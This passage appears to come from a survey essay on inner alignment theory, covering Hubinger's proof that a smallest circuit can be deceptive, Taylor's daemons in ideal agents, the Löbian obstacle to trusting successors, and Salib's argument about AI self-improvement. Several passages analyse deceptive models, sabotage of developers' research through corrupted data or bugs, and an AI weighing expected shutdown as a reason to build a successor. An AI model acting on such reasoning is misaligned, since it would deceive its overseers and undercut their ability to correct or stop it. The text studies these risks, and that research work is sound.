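A circuit therefore reaches the threshold $B$ on the large task exactly when it reaches $B$ on average over the set. In both cases, the smallest circuit that does so is $\pi_{\text{learn}}$. This circuit behaves deceptively in some state of $T_{\text{bad}}$, and every state of $T_{\text{bad}}$ is also a state of $T^*$. So there is a single task whose smallest adequate circuit is deceptive.

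### Why a fast search can find a slow model

In Hubinger's case, the circuit may have no gates that reason about deception, so the argument from waste, in which we can always delete such gates, may not apply. The circuit contains a general procedure for finding policies, and the deceptive policy appears only when that procedure runs on the data of $T_{\text{bad}}$. If we delete part of the procedure, the circuit also gets worse at the other tasks.

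Pressure for a small circuit need not favour a search that finds lean, honest policies, even though a deceptive policy also takes gates to run, because the circuit's size includes the gates used to find a policy as well as those used to run it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful search takes 1,000,000 gates and finds a policy that needs 1,000 gates to run, while a quick search takes 200,000 gates and finds a clumsier policy that needs 5,000. The smallest circuit uses the quick search, for a total of 205,000 gates rather than 1,001,000. Its policy uses five times as many gates as the best one available, which leaves plenty of room for a check on whether training is over.

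The result can change if the circuit uses the policy many times after finding it. With $k$ uses, the quick search still gives the smaller circuit as long as

$$200{,}000 + 5{,}000k < 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000k,$$

that is, for fewer than 200 uses. Beyond that, the extra search pays for itself. A preference for speed therefore reaches the inner policy to some extent, and more so the more often the system reuses what it has found. It reaches the policy only as one item in the total cost, however, and a one-off task gives it little weight.

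Hubinger remarks that, in a sense, the circuit does its best to find and run a policy that solves the problem, but the easiest policy to find may be harmful on some input. Hubinger and colleagues had located the danger in the objective that a model learns. Here the model's way of searching is also dangerous, even when the objective is right. The circuit as a whole had an incentive to be small, but it had no matching incentive to find small circuits itself. Fixing this would require a training process whose models use the same process in turn, and Hubinger left open which processes have this property.

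### Objections to the construction

A reader pointed out that the proof works for any property $C$ that a policy can have in a state, not only deception. For example, if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks ever outputs the number seven, then some single task has a smallest circuit that outputs seven. The proof also doesn't need the assumption about search, only a circuit that is the smallest for the set and deceptive on one member. The converse holds too, because a single task is a set with one member. The reader concluded that Hubinger had shown two open problems to be equivalent.

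Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general. He said he had included the search because it gives a plausible explanation of why the assumptions might be true, and that he would be much less confident in them in other settings. So the theorem holds but establishes rather little, and its significance depends almost entirely on whether tasks like the ones he describes exist, which he does not prove.

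Another reader doubted the first assumption. People use machine learning to recognize images because nobody can write a program that does it directly. If such a program exists, it should be faster than one that has to learn first. By the argument from waste, the smallest circuit has no superfluous reasoning about deception, and the same logic implies that it should have no superfluous search and would contain the answers instead.

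Hubinger replied that stored answers take many gates when there are many tasks. If a ready-made rule takes 10,000 gates per task and a learning procedure takes 5,000,000 gates however many tasks there are, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 500 tasks. (A computer program could keep a huge table in memory and read one entry, but in a circuit every gate counts, used or not. This is one reason the smallest circuit and the fastest program aren't quite the same.) Hubinger also gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. He would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent over a large enough set of such functions.

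The reader accepted that a plain table would lose but still expected the best circuit to consist of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. He saw learning as what one does without knowing enough to write down the heuristics. Neither side had a proof. Hubinger's position seems stronger for tasks that supply new data each time, because a heuristic that extracts a rule from unfamiliar data is already a kind of learning. This doesn't settle whether the heuristic must also search over policies rich enough to be deceptive, and the bowl-shaped functions don't settle it either, since their lowest points are only numbers.

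Christiano considered the construction a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. In a comment added in 2021, he asked whether the search for small circuits had caused the deception or was only an "innocent bystander" to another search that had. If the other search was the cause, developers might be able to apply the preference for speed recursively, giving a model that runs its own search an incentive to take the same precaution.

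He imagined that developers have a "safe" search that penalizes computation, never produces deception and works as well as ordinary search. They use it to find a model, which then has to forecast something that nobody can check for years. The model runs an ordinary search of its own, finds a predictor that did well on past data, and passes on its forecast. Human evaluators have to judge the forecast by how the model arrived at it. If they understand why safe search is better, they will trust a predictor found by safe search over one found by ordinary search whenever the two disagree. Their ratings then push the model towards running the safe search itself.

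This would repair Hubinger's case, but it requires a safe search that is competitive, evaluators who understand the reasons for it, and a way for them to tell which search the model actually ran. Christiano called it totally unclear whether a preference for speed could work recursively, though he found it plausible enough that the counterexample shouldn't scare people away from the approach. He aimed to leave the model in as good a position as its developers, with the same problem and the same precautions against it, and wasn't hoping for a guarantee.

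### An ideal agent that simulates a civilization

Christiano's second way of putting his intuition, that a daemon's useful work can be separated from the daemon, goes back to an argument in Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, published in February 2017. Taylor, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment, says she is mostly restating Christiano's ideas.

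In Taylor's example, agent A wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization, B, and ask B for a design. B may have good reason to supply a rocket that reaches Neptune, because that helps B too. But the rocket might carry robots that B has programmed to serve B's values. Taylor found it odd that A would do better by thinking about B thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly, since A computes every one of B's thoughts.

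Her formal model gives each design $r$ a degree of success $s(r)$ and a degree of treachery $t(r)$, both between 0 and 1. The two agents want

$$U_A = s(r) - 0.1\,t(r), \qquad U_B = s(r) + 0.1\,t(r).$$

A and B both care mostly about success but disagree about treachery. A knows some logical facts $Y$ (facts that follow from computation alone, such as a digit of pi), and B knows some logical facts $Z$. B sends a message, and A then picks a design. If A knows $Z$ as well as $Y$, it can choose the design that maximizes its own expected utility given both, so it has no reason to look at the message and B cannot influence A.

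Problems arise when A doesn't know $Z$. In Taylor's example, a rocket succeeds only if the hash of its design, an unpredictable string of bits computed from the design, starts with 100 zeros. The rocket is treacherous if the first bit of the design is 1. B knows two designs that succeed, one harmless and one treacherous. A knows nothing useful, so its guess would succeed with a probability of only about $2^{-100}$.

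| What A builds | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| The harmless design | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The treacherous design | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| A harmless guess of its own | about 0 | about 0 |

B sends the treacherous design. A can check that it works and can even see that it is treacherous, but builds it because 0.9 is better than nothing. Taylor assumes that both agents follow causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses whatever has the best effects at the moment of choice. If B expected A to refuse any treacherous design, B would do better to send the harmless one. In practice, A would find it harder to refuse treacherous designs, because the first bit wouldn't show which ones they are.

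Taylor thought it strange for an idealized agent to be in this position, because A could in principle learn everything that B knows by watching its own simulation of B. Some idealized reasoners fall short of this, such as logical inductors, which estimate the probability of mathematical claims by running a market among many simple trading programs. A trader may already have computed a fact that the market can learn only from the trader's bids. Taylor suggested that one might design a reasoner that takes account of every logical fact computed anywhere within it.

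Keeping internal sub-processes aligned might be impossible if the most efficient way to work out certain facts is to simulate agents with other values, and the facts can't be separated from those agents' thinking. That would count against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. An agent with the wrong goal would then have to rely on agents with other goals to do some of its thinking.

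A reader raised the more ordinary difficulty that exact methods can take too long. Suppose an exact method takes around $2^n$ steps and a shortcut that nobody fully understands takes around $n^2$. For $n = 50$, that is about a million billion steps against 2,500. An agent with limited time has to use the shortcut, which may have a small bias of unknown direction. The agent could perhaps extract the information implicit in the shortcut, but another reader replied that this might take unreasonably long too. So Taylor's first argument supports the conclusion that an agent is safe from capture by its parts if it can quickly absorb what they have computed. Real systems use specialized parts precisely because doing everything centrally would take too many resources.

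### Daemons as a running cost

Twelve days later, Taylor discussed such limits in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* (2017). She still thought her first argument was probably right in some cases, but no longer in all, and she gave three reasons.

Keeping all logical knowledge in one place is hard, so an efficient agent will probably store and produce it in many places. For example, it might train small neural networks for particular sub-tasks, and those networks may be misaligned. Hardware errors can also corrupt the goals of subagents. Error-correcting codes can protect against this, but they use up resources. Approximate methods often need far less computation than exact ones but sometimes give wrong answers. Taylor's example is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which estimates probabilities by random sampling. If an agent uses such a method to choose goals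 for its subagents, some of them will get the wrong goals.

In each case an agent could prevent more errors by using more resources, but at some point preventing another error takes more resources than it is worth. Taylor therefore expected the most efficient agents to have some daemons and to use some of their resources to suppress them, as a body does with its immune system. She pictured the agent as a tree, with an overall goal at the top and layers of subagents with their own subgoals below it, where a goal can be corrupted at every level.

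A small calculation shows what such spending could buy. Suppose that each level sets the wrong goal for the next with a probability of 5%, that errors are independent, and that setting goals takes up 5% of the work at each level. If the agent sets each goal three times and goes with the majority, it spends 10% more. The probability of an error falls to at most

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.007.$$

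The chance that ten levels in a row are all correct rises from about 60% to about 93%. The extra runs help against random mistakes but not against a systematic flaw, which would affect all three attempts alike.

The 10% also compounds across nested levels. Taylor illustrates this with a society in which the world spends 10% more on security against domination by nations, each nation spends 10% more on security against its cities, each city does the same for individuals, and so on down to the parts of cells. Each level's spending includes the security spending of all the levels below it, so the increases multiply. With $n$ nested levels, total spending is $1.1^n$ times the original. If each level instead added 10% of the original total, total spending would be only $1 + 0.1n$ times the original.

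| Nested levels | Cost if the increases multiply | Cost if they only add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 117 | 6.0 |

At moderate depths, the overhead is unpleasant but bearable. If every part of a system divides into ten smaller parts, a system with a trillion elementary parts has only 12 levels and would need roughly three times the resources. The main difficulty for theorists is that the overhead has no upper limit. They can't prove that a safe agent can be as efficient as an unsafe one, up to a fixed factor, if that factor keeps growing with the size of the system. Taylor wasn't sure how realistic this "fractal" picture is, but she thought it plausible enough to be an obstacle to a formal analysis of alignment.

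She was more hopeful about another kind of protection, which needn't reduce efficiency. As in the regress argument of *It Can't Be Mesa-Optimizers All The Way Down*, takeovers by daemons must either go on for ever or end with an agent whose defences work. She compares daemons to cancer in whales. Cancer can take over a single whale, but it then can't gather food and would need protection against further cancers. Any animal that lives as whales do has to spend resources on such protection, so cancer doesn't put whales at a particular disadvantage against their rivals. An individual whale can still get cancer, though. Likewise, even if agents with our values can compete with agents that have other values, a particular AI system may still lose its goals to a daemon.

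A reply to Taylor considered the other possibility, that it really is "daemons all the way down". A sophisticated agent might accept that its daemons will sometimes overthrow it, because agents like it gain as much on average by overthrowing others. The main threat to this arrangement would be defectors that build immune systems, since they could take over their creators without being taken over themselves. The commenter thought such defectors would lose if competition inside the system was fierce enough, because their defences would slow them down.

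If this is correct and defence keeps requiring more resources as complexity grows, efficient agents would end up serving a compromise among whatever values efficient daemons tend to have, and human values would not have a large share in it. The commenter thought this was the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to fail, but also thought it quite unlikely that the overhead was large enough today to cause an unrecoverable problem. The arrangement also depends on gains and losses balancing out over many agents, but people who build one AI system and want it to keep one particular goal do not benefit from what its daemons gain elsewhere.

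Taylor also warned that an agent's immune system may miss threats from outside the world the agent cares about. An agent that cares only about an idealized mathematical world but runs on physical hardware will guard against errors that are possible in that world, such as faulty approximations. It may ignore "row hammer" attacks, in which a program flips bits in a computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows. Its subagents could exploit this weakness even if the agent has invested heavily in security.

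### From ideal cases to trained networks

If Hubinger's assumptions are true, the smallest circuit for at least one task is deceptive, so a preference for speed can't guarantee inner alignment on its own. This worst-case argument doesn't establish whether such tasks are common. Hubinger left open whether a penalty on computation could be part of a solution.

The argument also doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, because gradient descent doesn't look for the smallest circuit. Developers usually fix the size of a network before training, and the network then performs roughly the same number of operations on an input whether or not some of them are wasted. A network with room to spare could contain the 500 superfluous gates from the earlier example without being larger or slower. The argument from waste therefore gives less reassurance about ordinary networks than about minimal circuits.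 Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, so it may not reach a solution, whether deceptive or honest, if no path of improvements leads there.

Realistic training also favours simple solutions, for instance because a network uses the same weights in many places. Christiano therefore didn't think his question was very important in itself, but he hoped that working on it would produce concepts for harder problems. When a reader asked whether he meant that daemons were too complicated to arise in practice, he answered that a preference for simplicity clearly leads to daemons in the limit. That limit is an unbounded search over programs, which no developer can run.

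The assumption that a model will learn to learn without anyone intending it has some support: Hubinger cites Ortega and colleagues, who argued that this can happen even when all the data come from a single source. Researchers have since found that small transformers run steps of gradient descent internally, but only to fit a matrix. For Hubinger's second assumption to hold in a trained network, its inner search would have to cover policies that can distinguish between situations and could gain by behaving differently in them. Taylor's conditions for misaligned subagents are easier to meet. An agent meets them if it trains small networks for its sub-tasks and lacks the resources to check them all thoroughly.

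## Theoretical arguments about building a trustworthy successor

A creator can inspect its subagents while they work and replace the ones that go wrong. A successor may replace its creator or become too capable for the creator to control, so the creator has to decide beforehand whether to trust it. Theorists have studied whether a reasoning system could prove that its successor deserves this trust. A later argument about incentives concerns whether a system without such assurance would build a successor at all.

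### Trusting a successor without predicting it

A successor is useful mainly because it will find better actions than its creator can. But this means that the creator can't list those actions in advance and check them one by one. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released in January 2015, examine how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. (The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds greater than one's own.)

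The Alignment Forum's entry on *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win. Formal models apply the same idea by requiring a creator to refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The creator may prove that every action the successor takes will meet some condition, without knowing which actions those will be.

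### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple model of this kind in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents much like itself, which approve others in turn. In the simplest version, the agent has a goal $G$ and a formal system $T$, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. It takes an action $b$ only if it can prove in $T$ that $b$ achieves $G$.

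Suppose that the successor follows the same rule and uses the same system, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The creator knows the successor's design, so it can prove that the successor takes an action only if $\Box(b \to G)$. To approve the successor, it needs to get from there to $b \to G$ itself. For every possible action, it therefore has to prove

$$\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G).$$

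In words, if the successor can prove that an action achieves the goal, then the action really does achieve it. This looks harmless, since the creator relies on $T$ for all its own decisions. However, Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules it out. For any such system that can reason about its own proofs,

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

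where $T \vdash \varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) draws the moral that a proof system can't trust itself except when it already knows the answer. If the creator could prove the condition for every action, it could also prove directly that every action achieves the goal, including obviously useless ones. A system that proves this is no guide to action.

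The proof of the theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and construct a sentence $\psi$ for which $T$ proves

$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi).$$

If $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, because the two are equivalent. It also proves $\Box\psi$, because it can verify its own proofs, and together these give $\varphi$. $T$ can carry out this argument, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$. Combined with the assumption $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, this gives $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. So $T$ proves $\psi$, and therefore $\Box\psi$, and $\varphi$ follows. If $\varphi$ is a falsehood such as $0 = 1$, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

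In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver explains why delegating is harder than acting. An agent can accept a second agent's judgement about one particular action without accepting any others, but to delegate in general it has to affirm in advance that every such judgement will be correct. A machine considering rewriting its own source code is in the same position, and it can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change.

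### Ways round the obstacle

The most direct way round is to give the successor a weaker system. Start with some basic system $T_0$ and build stronger ones by adding, at each step, the assumption that whatever the previous system proves is true:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + \{\Box_{T_k}\varphi \to \varphi \;:\; \text{all sentences } \varphi\}.$$

An agent that reasons in $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$. The $T_0$ agent can't approve another successor in this way. An agent that starts with $T_{100}$ can therefore have a hundred generations of successors. The later agents may still be excellent engineers, because the axioms they lack concern the reliability of proofs rather than engineering. But each agent is less able to vouch for a successor than the one before it, even though each is supposed to be more capable.

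Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to continue the sequence without end, but thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. Weaver calls such constructions clever but says they have a nonstandard flavour. He also notes that the problem becomes much harder if the second agent must be allowed to act. A self-modifying machine might avoid the problem by accepting limits on which parts of its own code it may rewrite. For example, it could leave its proof checker alone and require the checker to approve every other change.

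In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin similarly proposes that when programs modify themselves, each modification would have to carry a proof. Amin thinks progress in verification and language models makes this idea worth revisiting. With a fixed checker, nobody has to affirm in advance everything a successor will ever prove. But the checker can't improve, and the successor can use an insight only by turning it into a proof that the old checker accepts.

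Another approach is to change the logic. Löb's proof relies on certain assumptions, such as that a system that proves a statement also proves that it has proved it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief also make these assumptions, and that they become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences. In the case of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true by definition, so $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ holds for every sentence, and Löb's argument then proves every sentence, including false ones. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the problem while keeping what it presents as a defensible model of human-like knowledge and belief.

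Removing the obstacle completely would be undesirable, because an agent can also trust its successors too much. For example, an agent whose only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button could press it now or leave the job to a successor with the same goal. If the agent fully trusts the successor, it considers both options equally good. The successor reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

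### Trust without proof

People appoint deputies without proving theorems about them, and language models don't rely only on proofs when they write training scripts. Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99% confident in its successor's conclusions without having proved them. But Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. These results cover several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

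Self-reference still prevents an agent from always knowing its own probabilities exactly. An example is the sentence "This agent gives this sentence a probability below one half." If the agent knew its own probabilities exactly and gave the sentence 30%, it would know that the sentence was true and should give it 100%. If it gave 80%, it would know that the sentence was false and should give it 0%. This restriction is much smaller than the one Löb's theorem places on agents that rely on proof.

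*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a "heuristic estimator" that revises its estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. If an argument that a quantity is large would change the estimate, then an estimator that trusts itself should also change it when given only an argument that such an argument exists. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, but the paper acknowledges that the question can't be properly investigated without a clearer picture of how such an estimator would work.

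Working systems already select their successors by evidence. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, examines coding agents that edit their own code. Existing methods favour versions that score well on programming benchmarks, assuming that these will also lead to better versions later. The researchers found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further improvement. If benchmarks are a doubtful guide to a successor's later abilities, they are a worse guide to its goals, which they don't measure.

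Proof keeps an advantage in long chains, where small risks add up as they did in the $p^n$ model. If each of a billion modifications has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the system's goals, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Defenders of the proof-based approach doubt that ordinary judgement could make each step even that safe. But a proof also needs exact descriptions of the goal and of how the successor works. A creator that trains a neural network has neither, because it can't yet tell what objective the network has learned. It therefore runs into the inner alignment problem long before it runs into Löb's theorem.

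### Why a capable system might decline to improve itself

A creator without proof that its successor is trustworthy has to weigh the benefits of a better successor against the risk. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems will try to improve themselves, because improvements help them reach their goals over their entire future. He also argued that they will try to preserve those goals, so they will modify themselves with great care, but that they will work hard to make an improvement once they are confident in it.

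In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, considers what happens if that confidence is missing. He dated the first draft 11 May 2023 and posted it two days later. A shorter version appeared on the Alignment Forum, and Lawfare published the full paper on 20 May 2024. The Institute for Law & AI reposted the same version in 2026, crediting Lawfare as the original publisher and keeping the May 2024 date.

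Readers of the 2023 forum version asked why an AI couldn't modify itself instead of building another AI. Salib replied that this makes little difference, since the modified AI may also have different goals and would then not want to change back, and he added the point to the full paper in 2024. He also credits an earlier manuscript by Joshua Gans, who used economic models to argue that an AI might restrain itself. Salib tried to do without Gans's assumptions that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower models specialized in gaining power, and that it couldn't align them.

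Salib applies the standard argument about humans and AI to an AI and its successor. In his example, a paperclip-making AI builds a more capable one to collect steel. The new AI begins to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on. When the creator tries to intervene, the new AI destroys it.

The creator could instead give the new AI a copy of its own objective function. If that function rewards each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for resources. The creator can avoid this by having both optimize a single function that runs in one place, but the goals they learn may still differ from that function. For example, the creator may have earned its reward by bending metal and come to value bending for its own sake. The successor may find that casting is more efficient and come to value casting, in which case the creator would consider it a failure even though it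 makes more paperclips.

Salib cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues as evidence that systems do learn substitute goals. The researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys. In training, there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

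An AI can give a new network its objective function, but it can't pass on the goals it has learned unless it first finds them in its own weights. Salib concludes that aligning a more capable AI is roughly as hard for an AI as it is for people.

He thinks that even exact copies would be risky. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so its goals are likely to refer to itself. If an AI wants to maximize the metal that it bends itself, a copy would want the same for itself and would be a rival. Faster hardware seems less dangerous to him, though the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he adds that a mind running at very high speed may develop different priorities.

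### The order in which three abilities appear

According to Salib, whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system with its own goals. He rates each of the six orders in which an AI could gain these abilities twice, first taking the order as given and then also considering what the world would have to be like for that order to be likely.

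| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger, taken as given | Danger if the order were likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High | Low |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low | Low |
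| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib considers the third row by far the most likely because he expects AIs to gain easier abilities first. To see the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs the skills of a leading machine learning researcher. Alignment is harder still, since aligned AIs are only one of many kinds of capable AI. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human-level ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. People would then have a chance to solve alignment first.

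Some orders have lower values in the last column because they would be likely only in a fortunate world. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. If alignment came before any awareness of risk, it would have to happen without deliberate effort.

This reassurance depends on alignment being equally hard for everyone. If an AI could align a successor with its own simple goal long before people could align an AI with human values, the case in the fifth row might be likely but unsafe. A critic of the forum version, relying on intuition, thought this would favour the wrong systems, because a paperclip maximizer might be confident enough to proceed while an AI with human values would have to be more cautious. Another reader, also relying on intuition, answered that the number of things an AI cares about may matter little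 compared with the difficulty of passing on any goal.

The first row also covers very different cases. An AI that sees the risk a week after it starts improving itself may still be close to human level, but one that sees it after two years may be far beyond that level. Salib expects the pause to come at roughly human ability because nearly everyone can understand the risk.

Salib's evidence from existing systems was that GPT-4 could explain the risk arguments but didn't yet seem very good at machine learning research. Models now do parts of that research under human direction. The order in which these abilities appeared fits his prediction so far, but a model can explain a danger without that affecting what it does. These models also work on new AI because people ask them to, whereas his argument is about systems that decide according to their own goals. He excludes from it narrow tools that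 people use to improve AI and that have no model of their own goals, though he calls them a serious danger.

### Replies to Salib

An AI may have better access to itself than people have to it. It could run experiments on copies of itself, examine its own weights for longer than any human team, and delete each copy after a short task. It might not even need to describe its goals to use them. If it shows a copy of itself the successor's plans and asks which it prefers, the answers reflect what the original values. This is an advantage over human evaluators, whose judgements a model has to infer from limited feedback. But it helps mainly with choosing the right reward and doesn't make the inner alignment problem any easier.

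Many improvements also don't require a new mind. Readers suggested faster processors, better knowledge of the world, built-in search engines and narrow AIs for particular jobs. Salib agreed that some of these are less risky and said his argument concerns "improvements that could plausibly lead to unplanned changes in the model's goals". He thought the safer ones were less likely to transform an AI's abilities. This narrows his claim considerably. Several modest improvements could take an AI well beyond human level, and one reader pointed out that they might also make it clever enough to verify more fundamental changes.

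A short post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, draws a stronger conclusion than Salib's. It holds that a rapid takeoff by misaligned AI is impossible unless someone builds an AI that is misaligned and can also solve alignment, because no capable agent would willingly create a stronger one that might not share its goals. This assumes that the agent insists on a guarantee. An agent that maximizes expected value would accept a gamble. Suppose it can achieve an amount $v$ on its own, $V$ with an aligned successor and nothing with a misaligned one. If the successor is aligned with probability $q$, the agent should build it whenever

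$$qV > v, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{v}{V}.$$

If an aligned successor would achieve ten times as much as the agent, a probability of alignment just over 10% is enough to justify building it, but the agent needs about 91% if the successor would achieve only a tenth more. Partial drift is also easier to accept than complete failure, because a successor that is ten times as effective but devotes only half its efforts to the creator's goals still achieves five times as much for them.

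The threshold also depends on whether the agent expects to survive. If it sees an 80% chance that people will shut it down before it achieves anything, its expected achievement without a successor falls to $0.2v$, and the 10% threshold falls to 2%. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. He uses this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is also a reason for them to risk building a successor. His argument is strongest for an AI with modest goals and a secure future. An AI that has unlimited ambitions and expects to be deleted is more dangerous and has much less reason to wait.

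Even if most AIs prefer to wait, competition could reward those that don't. Salib compares this with the arms race among AI companies, though he suspects it may be closer to a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building regardless of what the others do, whereas in a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it can rely on the others to do the same. AIs might assure one another by sharing their code, or because they are copies and can infer one another's plans. There may also be only a few of them at first, which could make this easier.

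For trained networks, though, showing the code may prove little, because another AI would have to understand the weights to predict what the network will do. Salib acknowledges that this may be a hard interpretability problem. It is the same problem that keeps the AIs from aligning their successors. An agreement could also fail if even one AI doesn't see the danger or doesn't care about it.

Salib concedes that people could still push AI beyond human level without help from a self-improving system. He speculates that AIs might try to stop them by corrupting research data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. He presents this as a way AIs could save humans from themselves, but developers would have to regard it as sabotage by systems they no longer control. A reader doubted that this situation would be stable. Unless AIs gain the power to stop developers, their reluctance changes little, because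 developers can keep training a model or replace it, whether or not it would have approved of the result.

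## The case for enlisting an aligned model, and its circularity

Salib's AIs avoid building successors because a successor with different goals would be a loss by their own standards. The same self-interest supports a more hopeful argument about models that share their developers' objective. Such a model has its own reason to keep anything it creates from drifting away from that objective, so its developers may only need to tell it about the problem.

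Telling the model about the risk of drift could change its behavior without changing its goals. Suppose that a drifting sub-optimizer would reduce whatever the model values by 500 units, and that a thorough inspection would reduce it by 5. If the model estimates the chance of drift at 0.5%, its expected loss without an inspection is 2.5 units, so it skips the inspection. If it learns that the chance is closer to 10%, its expected loss rises to about 50 units, so it inspects.

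For this to work, five conditions have to hold:

1. The model is aligned with its developers' objective.
2. It recognizes that the problem applies to its own case.
3. It can inspect and change what it has created.
4. It is competent enough to succeed.
5. The developers can tell whether it did.

### How each condition can fail alone

Suppose a model orders stock for a chain of grocery shops, and its developers want customers to find what they came for. The model trains a small network to plan each day's orders. This planner compares many plans and picks the one that scores best by a standard it has learned. In training, every shortage was recorded, so a planner that minimizes recorded shortages behaves exactly like one that keeps food on the shelves. Later, the planner gains the ability to remove products from a shop's catalogue. Shortages can't be recorded for products that aren't in the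 catalogue, so the planner starts removing whatever is hard to supply.

This can happen because the model itself isn't aligned. If it too cares only about recorded shortages, it may inspect the planner carefully, find that they share a goal and give the developers good evidence of this. Second-level alignment has then succeeded, but customers still can't buy flour. A deceptive model could bring this about on purpose by choosing a way of searching for policies that tends to produce ones aligned with itself, as Hubinger notes in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

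An aligned model may fail to see that the problem applies to it. It may be able to explain inner alignment when asked, yet treat the planner as curve fitting with no objective to check. It then tests the planner on new weeks of sales but never on new powers, such as delisting. Information is most likely to help in this case, but less likely if the planner has formed inside the model's own activations and the model doesn't know there is anything to look for.

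Or the model may understand the danger but be unable to act. Its software might let it start a training run and use the finished planner, but not change the planner's weights or limit what the planner controls. The developers could grant wider permissions, but these would be just as useful to a misaligned model that tried to build its own goal into everything it made.

Even with the right goal, knowledge and access, the model may botch the repair. Suppose it adds training cases in which delisting lowers the score, and the planner stops delisting. The planner may now aim to serve customers, or it may have found another way to score well without serving them, such as keeping a single packet of everything on the shelf. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the general worry that people who adjust a system until their tests find nothing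 wrong may only have hidden the fault. He doesn't think this always happens, and he points out that training a system on a test is very different from holding the test back to check the result. A competent model would hold some tests back, but it would still have to think of tests that could reveal the fault.

The last possibility is that the model succeeds but nobody can tell. The developers receive a report that the planner is sound, with a long record of clean tests, but a model that had failed without noticing would have sent the same report. They must either discard a good planner or get used to accepting reports that can't be used to distinguish good planners from bad ones. They need better ways to obtain and check these reports, and the methods must work on models that may be dishonest.

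These conditions aren't equally important. If the developers could check for themselves that the planner serves customers, they would notice if any other condition failed in a way that affected the planner. If they can't, they have to rely on the model's report, and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the model is aligned.

### Who oversees the overseer

That makes the hopeful argument circular. Developers want to use the model to solve the inner alignment problem, but they first have to know that they have solved it for the model itself. If the systems a model creates inherited its alignment, developers would have to establish alignment only once. Enlisting the model could therefore still save them a great deal of work, but it wouldn't help them establish that the model itself is aligned.

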